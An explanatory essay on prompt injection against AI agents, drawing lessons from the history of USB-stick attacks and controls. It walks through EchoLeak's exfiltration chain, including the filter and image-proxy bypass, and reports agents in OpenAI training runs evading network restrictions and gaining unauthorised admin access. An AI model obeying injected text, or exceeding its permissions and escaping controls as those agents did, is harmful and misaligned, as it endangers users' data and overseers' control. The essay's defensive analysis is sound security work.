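# Treating AI agents as untrusted: prompt injection and the lessons of the found USB stick

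## Prompt injection and what it means to distrust an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text in reply. The attacker writes text that makes the model do something its user or operator did not ask for. It matters most for AI agents, which use a language model to search mail, open web pages, run commands or buy things on someone's behalf. These agents have to read text from strangers to be useful, and a stranger can put instructions in that text. Many organisations therefore treat whatever an agent reads as untrusted, and some treat the agent itself that way, much as they learned to treat a USB stick of unknown origin.

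### How an agent works

A language model alone can only write text. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it inside an ordinary program, called the harness, and supplies a set of tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a message. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. The harness runs the requested function, appends the result to the model's input, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

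Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to deal with the messages that came in overnight. The model writes a request to list new mail, and the harness appends a dozen subject lines to the model's context window, the single stream of text it processes. The model then requests the first message, and the harness appends it in full. Soon after, the model drafts a reply and requests that the harness send it. By the end of the job, the context window holds the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's one-line request and the full text of twelve messages, some from people the user has never met.

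The harness can mark where each message starts and stops. But the marks are more text in the same stream, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only use. Since the model chooses each step based on everything in its context window, a sentence in the fourth message can change what it does about the fifth, or about the user's bank statements. However, the model can only act on the mailbox by writing requests for the harness to carry out, so each request can be checked first.

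### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The early examples were direct injections, in which a chatbot's user typed in text that displaced the developer's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro described two types that same year, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak*. In goal hijacking the attacker substitutes their own task, and in prompt leaking the attacker gets the model to reveal hidden instructions or data. In a direct injection the attacker is the user, and the victim is usually the operator.

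Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023. They hid text in a web page, and a chatbot that processed the page overrode its operator's rules, although nobody had typed anything hostile into the chat. Google (2025) likewise distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker enters commands into the prompt, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in an outside source such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, and Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack can sometimes work without any direct input from them.

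The definition covers a wide range of harm. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), one user asks an assistant to research apartments, and text in a listing makes the assistant recommend that listing regardless of the user's stated preferences. Another user asks an agent to answer the overnight mail, and one message makes it find bank statements and send them to the attacker. The second case is theft. In the first, the user gets bad advice, but no private data leaves and the agent misuses no tool, so a defence that monitors only the agent's tool use would miss it.

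OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means giving someone a plausible reason to do the wrong thing. The popular image of an injection as a blunt command to ignore all previous instructions is getting out of date.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that they could extract a company's internal data by sending one of its employees an email. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. In Reddy and Gujral's scenario, the attacker has no account at the company, cannot query Copilot, and can only send mail. Copilot can search and answer questions but cannot send mail.

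1. An outside email arrives. It is plain text with no malware attached. Microsoft ran a classifier, a model trained to flag injection attempts, but the message passed because its wording resembled an ordinary business request to the human recipient.
2. Copilot retrieves the email. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material, and the attacker's message comes back among the results.
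3. Private data enters the same context. Internal material now sits in one window with the stranger's message. The model follows the instructions in the message, picks out sensitive details and writes them into a web address inside its answer. It also leaves the message out of its account of where the answer came from.
4. The data leaves. The address belongs to an image, and the chat program loads images automatically. Loading an image means sending its full address, secrets included, to a server.

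The attack had to get past two more safeguards at the last stage. Microsoft's filter for stripping outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one particular notation. A browser rule, the content security policy, allowed images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data went out through that service.

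Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click a link or even open the message. The attack still required someone to keep using Copilot as usual.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News, in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked link notation from incoming outside content. They also cite reports of new options to keep external communications out of what Copilot uses in certain contexts. Stripping images and links removes one means of attack. Excluding outside communications comes closer to addressing the cause, but an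 assistant that disregards outside mail will miss things the employee wanted it to find.

Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known use of a prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That seems too strong. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. In those leaks, the stolen data travelled in a link that the user had to click, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. One of them, published in 2024, was also in Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak was "real-world" in the sense that the product was live, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

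According to Willison, such leaks become possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and some way of sending data out. Copilot had all three, even though it could only look things up and answer questions.

### Three claims about trust

People who call an agent untrusted can mean at least three different things, and they often run them together.

1. The content is untrusted. Any text in the context window that someone other than the user or operator could have written may carry an attacker's instructions.
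2. The agent is untrusted once it has read such content. From then on, its requests may in effect be the attacker's requests.
3. The agent is untrusted from the start. Its requests need checking even when it has read nothing from outside.

These three kinds of distrust lead to different designs for the mail assistant. An operator who distrusts only the content will label and scan outside messages, choose a model that is good at ignoring instructions in them, and then let the assistant send whatever it chooses. An operator who distrusts the agent after reading will let it write freely to a new supplier until an outside message enters its context window, and will then hold its outgoing mail for a check. An operator who distrusts the agent from the start will hold all its outgoing mail for a check.

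EchoLeak supports distrusting an agent once it has read untrusted content. Nothing suggests that Copilot was misbehaving before the email arrived, but afterwards its output served the sender. Labelling the email as suspect would have helped only to the extent that the model acted on the label.

Meta built its personal agent, Muse, on roughly this view. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that any such agent will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, so Meta designed the system to "assume the agent may be under attack" and to limit the damage. For an agent like this, distrust after reading and distrust from the start differ little in practice, because Muse works in the background on a user's inbox and its context will seldom be free of other people's text. The effects of hostile text can also outlast a conversation. In 2024 the security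 researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile document or website could plant instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app that made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and two security groups argue for distrusting the model from the start. They want designers to treat it as an operating system treats an unknown program, with no assumptions about its behaviour or its resistance to manipulation. They argue that a security argument should hold whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, an error or a goal the model acquired in training, but they do not claim that the model is malicious.

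One example involves no attacker. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between supposedly separate runs and to get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A rule that tightened an agent's permissions only after it had read a stranger's text would not have been designed to prevent this.

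A model that never followed injected instructions would remove the main reason for distrust after reading, but most of the reasons for distrust from the start would remain. Conversely, someone who thinks today's models behave well when left alone can reject distrust from the start and still be alarmed by EchoLeak. Judging whether a model is sound to begin with therefore takes largely different evidence from judging how easily a stranger can steer it.

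### Boundary, monitor and trusted base

Distrusting an agent, rather than the text it reads, only helps if something outside the agent can refuse its requests. Computer security has had terms for this since the 1970s.

A security boundary is a line that a request can cross only after passing a check that the requester cannot alter or avoid. The reference monitor performs this check by comparing each request with a policy, then permitting or refusing it. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security to hold, including the monitor and the policy.

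The mail assistant could instead work without a mail password. A separate program, the gateway, holds the password, and the assistant must ask it to send each message. An administrator has written a rule that the gateway applies to every request: mail may go only to colleagues and to people already in the user's address book. The boundary runs between the assistant and the gateway, and the gateway is the reference monitor. If an incoming message tricks the model into asking to forward bank statements to an unknown address, the gateway refuses the request. By the standard of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this is not a security violation, because the forbidden action never took place.

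The trusted computing base in this set-up is the gateway, its rule, and the parts of the operating system that stop the assistant from reading the password or rewriting the rule. The design is attractive because the model is outside this base, so nobody has to predict the model's behavior to know that the statements will not go to that address by mail.

The gateway controls only what the assistant sends by mail. The arrangement works only if every request passes through the gateway, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. If the assistant can also load a web page or an image, it can write the contents of the statements into the web address and bypass the gateway.

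That is close to what happened in EchoLeak. Of Copilot's safeguards, the browser rule came nearest to a reference monitor. Copilot could not change it, and it did block images from unknown domains, but its policy approved a service that would forward requests anywhere. The link filter was a fixed check with a gap in it. The classifier that screened incoming messages was itself a trained model making an estimate, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to relying on models for that job because nobody can state in advance exactly what they will let through. Once a message got past all of these, only the model's own judgement protected the company's files from the sender. The paper reaches the same conclusion about the earlier, click-based leak from Copilot, and counts the language model as part of the trusted computing base. Copilot's design relied on the model to that extent by default,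 even if no one at Microsoft had decided to trust it that far.

Even a monitor that nothing can get around has limits. It enforces the policy it has, which may not be what the user meant, and checking that a written policy captures someone's intentions remains an open research problem. The gateway above would let through a damaging message to a colleague. It also wouldn't stop the apartment listing attack, which ends in bad advice and involves no request that the gateway could refuse.

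Muse puts this idea into practice. According to Sheasha, the harness runs in an isolated compartment and never receives real passwords or keys, and every interaction with the outside world goes through a component called the Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. Meta also runs classifiers that look for injection attempts in the model's inputs and outputs, but the Sentinel is the part that fits the definition of a reference monitor. This is Meta's description of its own design at launch, and testing is needed to establish how well it works.

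### How exposed agents are now

EchoLeak was the work of researchers. It is harder to find out what attackers are doing. *AI threats in the wild*, which Google published in April 2026, is one of the few attempts to measure it. Google's threat intelligence teams searched for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Most of the matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google's language model, Gemini, judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the page around it. People then reviewed the results.

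Much of what remained was fairly silly. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reproduces examples including a page with invisible text telling AI readers to tweet like a baby bird, and an estate agency that wanted AI systems to call it the best in Delaware and Maryland. Other site owners gave summarising tools harmless guidance or tried to keep AI readers away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several sites carried commands meant to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to succeed, and found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

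Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published this relative rise without the underlying counts, so readers can't tell how many malicious pages there were. The figure measures attempts on web pages, not how many agents read those pages or followed the instructions in them.

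The search also starts from familiar phrases, so it mainly finds attackers who use them, and this limitation matters more than the percentage. The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's classifier because it read like office correspondence. If the best attacks now look like social engineering, this kind of search will miss many of them. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and doesn't include private email. The study is decent evidence that crude injections are on the open web and that few people there were putting much effort into them in early 2026. It provides almost no evidence about a careful attacker who writes to one company. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that it had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers, but expected them to put considerable time and money into it.

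Attackers now have more targets. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). OpenAI followed later in September with Dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer and access to whichever apps the user connects, and lists a separate check before a dot acts.

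OpenAI at first offered Dots only to subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to its $20 tier and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Depending on what the user connects, a dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request, whereas Copilot in early 2025 could not even send a message. A product for the general public can therefore meet Willison's conditions, since it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and has several ways to send data out.

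Meta evidently expects some attacks to succeed. Its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. In late November, eleven weeks after the launch, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws that let one malicious web page reach a Muse user's private chats.

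## What organisations learned from found USB sticks

Organisations have spent about twenty years deciding how to handle USB sticks, which can also carry content from strangers. Most of the controls they chose have a counterpart for AI agents, and there is a much longer record of what the USB controls achieved.

### Three ways a stick does harm

A USB stick can harm a computer in at least three ways, and a control that stops one may not stop the others.

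The computer may run a program on the stick automatically. Windows had a feature called AutoRun, which was meant to save people from having to find the installer on a new disc. When someone inserted a disc or stick, Windows looked for a small file named Autorun.inf and started the program it specified. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could exploit this by writing itself and a suitable Autorun.inf onto every stick plugged into an infected computer. The next computer the stick was plugged into then ran the worm. Conficker, which infected millions of PCs, spread partly this way, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011).

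If nothing runs automatically, the attacker can wait for a person to open a file. The file may be a program disguised as a photo, or a genuine document that exploits a flaw in the software that displays it. A malicious file can sometimes run code before anyone opens it, because many computers generate previews as soon as someone connects a stick. In 2013 a flaw in SketchUp, a 3D drawing program, let code run while the computer was making the preview.

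The stick may also pose as a different device. Every USB device has a controller chip that reports to the computer what kind of device it is. In 2014 Karsten Nohl and colleagues at SRLabs, a security research company, showed that the chips in many common sticks have no protection against reprogramming, and called the attack BadUSB. SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* explains that a reprogrammed stick can register as a keyboard and type commands, which the computer carries out as if the logged-in user had typed them. It can also imitate a network card and redirect the computer's traffic. Wiping the computer and reinstalling Windows may not remove the malicious code, which can sit in the chip of the stick used for the reinstallation or in the computer's webcam.

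Criminals have used the keyboard trick. In January 2022 the FBI warned that a group called FIN7 had been posting such devices to American transport, insurance and defence companies, according to The Record's *FBI: FIN7 hackers target US companies with BadUSB devices to install ransomware*. Some packages contained a letter about COVID-19 guidelines that appeared to come from the US health department. Others imitated an Amazon gift box, with a thank-you letter and a counterfeit gift card. The device typed commands that downloaded malware. In cases the FBI investigated, the group then installed ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

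### What people do with a stick they find

All of these attacks need someone to plug the stick in. The best-known early evidence that people will do so comes from *Social Engineering, the USB Way* (Stasiukonis, 2006). A credit union had hired Steve Stasiukonis's security company to test its defences, and staff had heard that a test was coming. He scattered 20 USB sticks around the car park, smoking areas and other places where employees went. Each carried a program that would collect passwords and machine details and email them to his team. Employees found 15 of the sticks and plugged all 15 into company computers. His team used the stolen data to get into further systems.

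This was one workplace, described by someone who sold such tests, and there was nothing to compare it with. Stasiukonis was outside the building, so he only imagined employees browsing through planted image files and unknowingly starting the program. It is unclear from his account whether Windows or the employees started it.

In April 2015, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues ran a more careful test, described in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. They dropped 297 sticks around the University of Illinois campus. Every file on the sticks was a web page, whatever its name suggested, and included an image stored on the researchers' server. When someone opened a file on a computer with an internet connection, the computer requested the image and the researchers logged the request. (EchoLeak used the same automatic image loading to send out stolen data.) Nothing on the sticks ran by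 itself, so the researchers could not detect anyone who plugged one in without opening a file.

People opened files on 135 of the sticks, or 45%. A summary by one of the researchers, *Concerns about usb security are real* (Bursztein, 2016), gives the figure as 48%, but the paper's counts come to 45%. People picked up 290 of the sticks, so the paper puts the share plugged in at between 45% and 98%. The upper figure is too high, because finders returned 54 sticks and the paper reports that 36 of these had never been in a computer. This lowers the maximum to about 86%.

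Someone connected the first stick within six minutes, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. Warnings began to appear on Reddit about a day after the first drop, but people kept plugging the sticks in.

The researchers had labelled some sticks "confidential" and others "final exam solutions", attached keys to some, put a return address on others and left the rest plain. The tempting labels made little difference. People opened 50% of the sticks with either label, 53% of those with keys and 45% of the plain ones, and differences of that size could easily be chance. Sticks with a return address were opened least often, at 29%, probably because the finder could write to the owner. With only about 60 sticks of each type, even the gap between these and the plain sticks would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

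Of the 62 people who answered a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the stick and 18% said they were curious. They answered just after learning that they had fallen for a test, so some may have given a more flattering motive than the real one. Some of the sticks held a résumé, where a finder would expect to see the owner's contact details. Among the finders of those sticks who agreed to take part, 14 opened the résumé first and 13 opened the holiday photos first.

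Most respondents took no precautions. Ten scanned the files with antivirus software, and a few protected their own machines by using someone else's, including one who reported having "sacrificed a university computer". The respondents seemed similar to other people at the university in computer expertise and security habits.

The 45% figure may not hold elsewhere. Tischer and colleagues cite a study for the trade association CompTIA in which researchers left 200 sticks in busy public places in four American cities, and finders opened 17% of them. They also cite a master's thesis in which people opened 11 of 30 sticks in a commercial area and the same number in a residential one. An attacker may not need a rate as high as 17%, because one stick in one computer on the right network can be enough.

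### Agent.btz, the Pentagon's ban and Stuxnet

In October 2008 analysts at the US National Security Agency noticed that a program inside the military's classified networks was trying to send signals out. The military kept these networks separate from the public internet, but people carried files to and from them on USB sticks. The program, known as agent.btz, copied itself onto any stick plugged into an infected computer, and from there onto the next computer the stick was used in.

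Nobody established how the code first got in. Officials quoted in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) thought the most likely explanation was that someone in Afghanistan used a stick at an internet café and then put it in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of sticks but never identified the first infected one. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, wrote more firmly in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on a stick, which went into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Some of the officers who worked on the clean-up said in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) that they found this hard to back up.

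They had some reason for doubt, because agent.btz was unimpressive. It was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk in 2007, and Shachtman notes that switching off AutoRun would have stopped it spreading. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that it had contacted its controllers or sent them any secrets. Yet the clean-up took nearly 14 months. The head of Strategic Command, the part of the military then responsible for defending its networks, asked how many computers were on those networks and had not received an answer after more than a month.

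In November 2008 Strategic Command banned USB sticks, memory cards and some other removable media throughout the Defense Department. Officers in the field objected because many of them used sticks to download combat imagery and share reports. New infections subsided in early 2009, but technicians were cleaning and reformatting machines during the same months, so the ban alone does not explain the decline.

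On 12 February 2010 the command allowed limited use again. The conditions, as listed by Garamone (2010), in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*, were strict:

- Units could use sticks only for essential operations, and only sticks that the government had bought, owned and inventoried.
- Special kits would scan and filter what the sticks carried.
- Nobody could put a personal stick into a military computer, or a military stick into an outside computer without authorisation.
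- Auditors would check randomly chosen users and drives.

The Air Force kept its ban until it had worked out its own procedures, according to *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network* (Hoggatt, 2010).

Officially, the department lifted the ban because it had developed ways to use sticks safely. In a Wired report reposted as ComSec LLC's *Hackers, Troops Rejoice* (2010), a cyber defence specialist at Strategic Command said that not much had changed and that the command lacked the support to enforce such a ban indefinitely. Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) also called the ban unpopular and potentially unenforceable. Both explanations may be true. The ban had a lasting effect on some units, which had found other ways to move their data and, according to the command, might not want the sticks back.

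Stuxnet, a state-sponsored worm, reached a better guarded target. Its creators used a USB stick to infect disconnected computers inside Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, according to Slashdot's *"BadUSB" Exploit Makes Devices Turn "Evil"*. Analysts believed it used AutoRun, but it also exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, so switching AutoRun off would not have been enough. Disconnecting a network prevents attacks over the internet, but people still need a way to bring in files.

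### The controls and what gets past them

Because of that need, official guidance today mostly regulates portable media instead of banning them. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), from the US standards institute, covers the computers that run industrial equipment. Legitimate uses it lists include updating the firmware of a device on an isolated network and taking log data away for diagnosis. It calls for procedural, physical and technical controls together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) requires organisations to put in place and maintain a policy for managing media, usually closely tied to their policy on removable media. The controls such a policy can use have quite different gaps.

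A complete ban on USB sticks keeps out both infected files and disguised keyboards, if people obey it. Bursztein argues that cloud storage has made a ban less unreasonable than it once was. To help enforce it, he suggests denying Windows users access to the file that sets up USB storage, but this only blocks devices that present themselves as storage. A stick that registers as a keyboard will still work, because the computer has to accept keyboards.

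Allowing only approved devices keeps out sticks from the car park and from employees' homes. It does not help when someone plugs an approved stick into an infected computer and brings it back, which is presumably why the Pentagon restricted where its own sticks could go. Software that enforces a list of approved devices also relies on the identity each device reports, and SRLabs warns that a malicious device can easily get past generic lists.

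A scanning station is a computer set aside for checking sticks before anyone uses them elsewhere. It is good at catching malware that antivirus companies already know about but much worse at catching new malware. Its scanner examines only the files and cannot read the firmware in a stick's controller chip, so a BadUSB device that stores only holiday photos would pass. Because many sticks are plugged into the station, an infection there could spread to all of them.

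Opening the files on a disconnected computer confines the damage to that computer, at least at first. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American group that advises the public, recommends keeping a computer for this purpose in places such as libraries and schools, where people often leave sticks behind. After a woman's arrest in 2019 at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida club, a Secret Service agent testified that when a colleague plugged in her stick, it began installing files and the colleague had to stop the analysis. Schneier (2019), in *Hey Secret Service*, saw this as bad forensics. An official replied that the agency examines such devices only on forensic computers separate from its network, which would have limited the damage to one computer.

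But somebody may need the files elsewhere, and copying a document from the disconnected machine to an office computer can copy the malware too. Agent.btz spread through this kind of transfer.

Rebuilding the files addresses that problem. A program reads the incoming document, extracts the text and pictures, and writes them into a new file in a simpler format, leaving behind macros, scripts and anything malformed. Unlike a scanner, it does not have to recognise an attack to remove it. The new file may lose useful functions, such as a spreadsheet's macros, and a software update cannot go through the process at all because the recipient needs the code. The conversion program also has to read hostile files without being compromised by them. The new document still contains whatever its author wrote, so rebuilding does not stop a false invoice.

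Staff training is the only one of these measures that can protect a computer the organisation does not manage, such as an employee's laptop at home. The drop experiments are discouraging about training. The credit union's employees were expecting a test, and the people who opened files at Illinois were about as knowledgeable as their peers. These results show that ordinary awareness is not enough, but neither study compared trained people with untrained ones, so they do not show what good training could do. Bursztein puts education first among his recommendations but questions how well it works.

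The advice can also be muddled. The National Cybersecurity Alliance sensibly tells people to hand a stick found at work to the IT department, but it also suggests examining unknown sticks through a data blocker. A data blocker lets a phone charge safely from a public port by cutting the data lines, so a computer could not read a stick through one.

Giving people a place to hand in found USB sticks may work better than warning them about the sticks. Most of the people who returned sticks to the Illinois researchers were lost-and-found contacts or IT staff, and two-thirds of the returned sticks had never been plugged into a computer.

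### Changing the default

Disabling AutoRun requires nothing of the person using the stick, but Microsoft took a long time to do it for everyone. Administrators could already turn the feature off with a setting, but US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* (2009) describes how Windows did not fully apply that setting until Microsoft issued a correction. In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would no longer run programs automatically from USB sticks. That November it offered the same change for older versions of Windows, as a download that users had to find themselves. It did not send the change out through Windows Update, the service that most computers use for routine fixes, until February 2011.

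Shostack (2011) explains in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* that Microsoft delayed the change because AutoRun was working as designed and had legitimate uses, and because other companies were concerned about losing it. Microsoft therefore called the change a "non-security update", left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs, and provided a tool for anyone who wanted the old behaviour back.

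Infections then fell quickly. By May 2011, Microsoft's malware removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Windows Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports that infections by malware that abused AutoRun fell from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to a little over 400,000 in May 2011. The 82% in Computerworld's headline is the fall since January 2011 on one version of Vista, the largest of the three falls it lists. Infections on XP fell by 62% on the same measure.

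Computers whose Microsoft antivirus software was already blocking these worms also benefited, because they now encountered fewer of them. Microsoft attributed the drop to fewer infected machines spreading the worms.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group. When the update went out, Shostack also cautioned that Microsoft could not say how many computers had been infected through AutoRun, because the same malware usually spread in several ways. Still, the drop came almost immediately after the update, and it is hard to think of another cause that fits the timing so well.

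Anyone who understood the danger could download the fix from November 2009, but infections still peaked seven months later. The 2011 update contained the same code, and Microsoft no longer relied on users to find it. The comparison involves the same users and the same worms, and it is much better evidence for changing a default than the drop experiments are against training.

The change dealt with only one of the ways a stick does harm, and did not fully stop even that one. *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) reported that AutoRun malware was causing trouble again by December 2012. In a comment on Schneier's post, the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev pointed out that AutoRun still worked from U3 sticks, which have a section that appears to Windows as a CD. Australia's manual avoids this gap on paper, since its rule, as given in myctrl.tools' *ISM-0341*, is to disable automatic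 execution for removable media, with no exception for discs.

The new default also could not stop people from opening files. Microsoft attributed more than a third of malware in the first half of 2011 to abuse of AutoRun and 45% to user interaction, typically through social engineering. The Illinois experiment, four years after the update, worked without AutoRun because people opened the files themselves. Most of them said they were trying to find the owner. A return address gave them another way to do that. It was the only thing the researchers put on a stick that seemed to make people less likely to open it, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

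## How far an AI agent resembles a found USB stick

The comparison between an AI agent and a USB stick found in a car park has no clear originator and can mean quite different things. One example is the blog post *Your AI Coding Assistant Has a Back Door*, which is about MCP servers. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting an assistant to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that supplies those tools. According to the post, a coding assistant accepts any local server in its configuration file without checking what it is, and a malicious software package can add a server to that file when a developer installs the package. The post likens this to a robot that trusts any USB stick someone plugs in and obeys whatever is on it.

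### Three things the stick could be

In that post the stick is an add-on. It could also be the text the agent reads, or the agent itself:

- A web page is the stick, and the agent is a computer with AutoRun on. An email or a shared document works the same way.
- An installed skill is the stick, and the agent is the computer. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds an ability to an agent.
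- The agent is the stick, and the company's network is the computer.

*AI Agents Security* treats the agent as the danger, though it does not mention USB sticks. It advises a company to regard an agent as an untrusted outside party, even if the company built it. It compares the company to a prison that lets a defence lawyer in to meet an inmate but does not assume the lawyer is on the prison's side.

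All three versions rest on the same argument:

1. The thing comes from strangers, or strangers can write to it.
2. The host acts on what it carries, using the host's own authority.
3. No inspection can certify that it is safe.
4. It should therefore get no access whose misuse would be intolerable.

The argument works well for a found stick and a computer with AutoRun on. It works less evenly for agents.

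### Testing the argument

**Strangers.** A web page easily meets this condition. *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents* gives the examples of a coding agent reading documentation in a public repository and a shopping agent comparing product pages. Keeping to respectable sites does not help much. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software, notes in text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* that many well-known sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets of text from elsewhere.

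A skill from a public marketplace resembles a found USB stick because it comes from a stranger, unlike a skill that a company's own staff wrote. The agent itself seldom comes from a stranger, because most companies buy one from a supplier they know or build their own. But strangers can feed it text through whatever it reads, including web pages. Comparing the agent to the stick therefore mostly repeats the worry about web pages, unless someone has a separate reason to distrust the model before it reads anything.

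In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security company Sophos warns that anyone who can message an agent like OpenClaw in effect gets the agent's permissions, which can include access to its user's mail, chat and password manager. That is the right worst case to plan for, but it overstates what usually happens. AutoRun started the program on a stick every time, whereas a model may ignore what it reads. OpenAI reproduces an email about "restructuring materials" that said ChatGPT had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

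Skills resemble AutoRun more closely than web pages do. Users install a skill for the agent to follow, so its writer does not have to trick the model into treating it as an instruction. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) explains that if a user has approved shell commands, file editing and network access for a session, every skill they install gets all three.

When the agent is the stick, it is more like a stick reprogrammed to pose as a keyboard, which borrows the user's authority, than one that relies on AutoRun. The company's network does not run anything the agent carries, but it accepts requests from an account that the company gave the agent. An agent's accounts can also be worth stealing for their own sake. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly has warned that some users have left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet (Krebs on Security, 2026). Anyone who finds a misconfigured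 one can read every password and key the agent uses.

Inspecting a page for hostile text is hard because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. OpenAI compares detecting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A skill should be easier to check, since it is a fixed set of files that someone can read before installing. Yet Trail of Bits, in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), found several ways past a scanner made by Cisco and also got past the scanning at ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. After ClawHub added that scanning, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified five malicious skills there that it had not blocked. Five missed skills are little evidence of how many the scanning did stop, but they show that passing the scan does not guarantee a skill is safe.

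Testing an AI agent can show how its model behaves in the tests, but no one can yet read the model's weights and certify how it will respond to an attacker's future messages.

The claim that no check is perfect is true in every version of the argument, but it proves less than it seems to. Companies routinely install spreadsheet programs, which no inspection can certify either. The lack of a perfect check matters when strangers can also supply the content and the host will act on it with wide permissions.

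**Access.** A web page has no accounts or permissions to restrict, so a rule of "no access" has to apply to the agent that reads the page. Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out one such rule in an online exchange. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, a mail assistant that opens a message from an unknown sender could do only what the company would let that sender do.

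The Willison–Bista rule is stricter than the argument requires. If the sender asks for a meeting, the rule would stop the assistant from checking the user's calendar because the sender cannot see it, and that would make it a poor assistant. The fourth step would let the assistant check the calendar if the user could accept a stranger learning about next week's appointments, but would still keep it from reading the bank statements. An operator who follows the fourth step has to decide which losses are tolerable, and the comparison with a USB stick does not help with that decision.

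The fourth step applies directly when the agent itself is compared to the stick, because the company chooses which accounts to give the agent. When a skill inherits all of the session's permissions, the operator has to limit those permissions before installing anything.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone can refuse a found USB stick, and Popular Science's *Don't plug in mysterious USB drives* recommends putting it in the nearest bin or, better, taking it to an electronics recycler. But an agent that refused strangers' text could not answer mail or compare products, so the advice most people remember about found sticks is the part that transfers worst. Organisations that needed portable media limited who could use a stick, for what, and in which computers, and those limits have counterparts for agents. A company can also decline to install a skill or to use an agent for a particular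 job.

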